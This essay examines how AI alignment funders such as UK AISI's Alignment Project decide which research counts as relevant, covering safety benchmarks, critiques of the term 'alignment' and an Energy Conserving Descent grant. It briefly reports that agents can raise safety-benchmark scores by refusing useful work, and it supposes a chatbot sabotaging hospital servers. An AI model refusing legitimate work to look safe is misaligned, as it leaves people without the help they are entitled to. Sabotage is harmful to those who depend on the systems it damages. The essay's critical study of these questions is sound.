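*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that the choice of benchmark could reverse the rankings. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it classified, 24 measured only safety, so an agent could score better on them by refusing to do anything useful.

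An improved score on a safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a project is relevant to alignment. An applicant could pick a benchmark on which scores rise with capability, or try several and report the one that favours her method. A funder would learn more by asking for a result on a named behaviour, such as flattery, and a test of whether the model is still useful.

### Is "alignment" too vague or too narrow?

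*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that "alignment" is too vague. In political theory, an empty signifier is a term with no fixed meaning, which different groups can support because each gives it its own meaning. The paper found researchers using "alignment" to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions and goals. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be aligned, so governments and companies can fund alignment work together without settling what they mean by it.

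The vagueness has to end when a model is trained, because someone must decide what counts as a good answer. Kirk and colleagues divide this into two decisions. The first is whether to ask raters a broad question, such as which answer is better, or a specific one, such as which is more honest. The second is whether to give raters a detailed definition or let them use their own judgement. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether her cancer is curable. One rater may think honesty requires a blunt estimate, while another may prefer an answer that first asks how much she wants to know. Developers will treat this disagreement as an error if they want a single standard, or as a finding if they want to learn what people value.

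A funder with one problem in mind should give its reviewers a detailed definition and check whether they agree on which proposals fit. If it instead wants to find out what different disciplines consider relevant, it should expect disagreement and record it. UK AISI has published its relevance criterion but not how often its reviewers agreed.

Kirk and colleagues also give a reason to think that technical definitions are too narrow. They think that asking which values to build in soon leads to asking whose values to build in. A definition based on what "people" intend doesn't settle whose values count. If a hospital wants a chatbot to persuade patients to leave sooner and the chatbot does so, it is aligned with the hospital, but the patients have good reason to object. Ren and colleagues list a related complaint, that "alignment" in practice often means serving businesses' preferences about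 tasks such as writing code, but they distrust verbal arguments on both sides.

These criticisms require different changes. A funder could make its call less vague by limiting it to deception and loss of control, but this would exclude most research on whose values count. Including that research, as Canada did in its call on value alignment, also lets in studies that do not examine any AI system.

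UK AISI's guidance does not answer Kirk and colleagues directly, but the design of its programme implies a reply. UK AISI calls alignment "a crucial subset" of the work needed to trust powerful AI, so it does not claim that alignment covers everything. Its two research questions also concern threats to collective security, which people with very different values would mostly want to prevent. A patient and a hospital manager may disagree about when the patient should go home, but neither wants the chatbot to sabotage the hospital's servers. This reply is convincing for extreme cases but less so for ordinary ones, where what one group considers safe may leave another worse off.

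### Three tests for Energy Conserving Descent

Silverstein and Ganguli are developing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) with an Alignment Project grant. It is a borderline case because it could make AI training both more predictable and cheaper. To separate these aims, it helps to ask what alignment failure the project addresses, what result would show progress, and whether a funder of ordinary AI research would support it.

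It helps to know how the method works. Ordinary training resembles a ball that rolls downhill with friction until it stops, where height represents the model's error. ECD removes the friction and makes the ball heavier as the error falls, so it slows down and spends more time in low places. If the ball has moved around chaotically for long enough, the probability of finding it at a particular setting of the model's internal numbers follows a formula given by Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*:

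p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

Here Θ is the setting, F(Θ) is its error, F₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible error, η controls how strongly training favours low error, and d is the number of internal numbers.

UK AISI hopes developers could use the method to steer training away from misaligned solutions. Its example is a drone that learns to look for hangars instead of landing pads, which can happen because both rules fit the training data.

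The formula does not solve this by itself, because it depends only on the error. If both rules have the same error, the formula gives their settings the same probability. If nine times as many settings produce the hangar rule as the pad rule, training would end with the hangar rule about 90% of the time. Knowing this would help developers, but they would still have to change the data or how they measure error to get the pad rule.

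A convincing experiment would use a task with two known solutions, only one of them intended. The researchers would predict how often training reaches each solution, run the training many times, and then show that they could raise the share of intended solutions. Faster training or lower error would not count as progress. In their paper, Silverstein and colleagues tested error and logical reasoning on a small model with 124 million parameters. They also claim that their change aids interpretability by letting researchers see which kinds of words parts of the model amplify. The paper appeared shortly before UK AISI announced the grant, so it is better evidence of where the team started than of what the grant has achieved.

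Ordinary funders of AI research would probably pay for the work on speed, but they would have less reason to pay for the experiment on steering. Silverstein and colleagues say that understanding and improving these models would "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". Their method stores about two extra numbers for each of the model's internal numbers, compared with about three for leading alternatives, so it could reduce the memory needed for training. ECD dates from 2022, three years before the Alignment Project opened, and one of the paper's three authors works at Zyphra, an AI company.

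The best argument against the grant is that anyone could use cheaper training, including developers who ignore alignment, while the benefit for alignment depends on an experiment that may fail.

The best defence of broad labels is that work on safety and work on performance are hard to separate. Parts of a language model can rotate together without changing its output, just as turning a clock's face and hands together doesn't change the time it shows. These rotations use up the ball's energy and prevent the chaotic movement that the formula assumes. Silverstein and colleagues fix this by adding random values that remove the symmetry. This makes ECD competitive with leading methods at this scale, but it may also be necessary for the predictions to hold in language models at all. Developers are also unlikely to adopt a more predictable method if it trains worse models, so any benefit for safety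 may depend on some work on performance.

Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on how much of the grant pays for the steering experiment. UK AISI's announcement does not include that figure.

### What funders could do

The simplest remedy is for funders to state the threat that research must address, as the Alignment Project did with its two questions. This leaves the choice of method open, so it excludes fewer outsiders than a list of approved techniques. But it works only if the funder's other documents are consistent with it, and UK AISI's answers to applicants were not.

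A funder can also require evidence of relevance. The Alignment Project had a relevance criterion, and Canada's 2025 Catalyst call made applicants explain how they would address official priorities. But a skilled writer can connect almost any AI project to safety in a few hundred words. Bluffing is harder when the question is more specific, such as "What result would show that this does not help with alignment?" A team that only wanted faster training would struggle to answer, but the ECD team could say that its predictions might be wrong or that it might fail to change which solution training reaches.

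Milestones help after the award. UK AISI pays against milestone reports, typically holds monthly calls with each team, and can stop funding or ask for some of the money back if a team cannot finish. For a project like ECD, it could make later payments depend on starting the steering experiment. Milestones suit theorists less well, for the same reason that AI Forge's 12-month deadline does.

A funder could protect unusual ideas by reserving a share of its money for exploratory work. The NIH's targeted calls are a close equivalent. Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying that his institute used them partly for "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review" and for neglected fields. The Alignment Project welcomed topics not on its list, but they had to compete with all the others. If it had reserved a fifth of its £27 million, it would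 have had about £5.4 million for exploratory work, and reviewers could have been stricter about relevance when awarding the rest.

All of this would be easier to check if funders published their reasons for each award. When UK AISI announced its 60 winners, it explained its interest in only three. Writing a paragraph on each winner to explain which threat the project addresses and why the fund should pay for it would take little time compared with the weeks that sponsors spent on each proposal. It would also help future applicants see how reviewers treated borderline cases.

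None of these remedies shows whether a grant led to research that would not otherwise have happened. The Challenge Fund asked applicants to propose such research, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim that theirs qualifies. UK AISI could get better evidence by checking, two years later, whether the teams behind the 41 proposals it shortlisted and then rejected did the research anyway. If most of them did, the grants probably caused less new work than the number of funded projects suggests.
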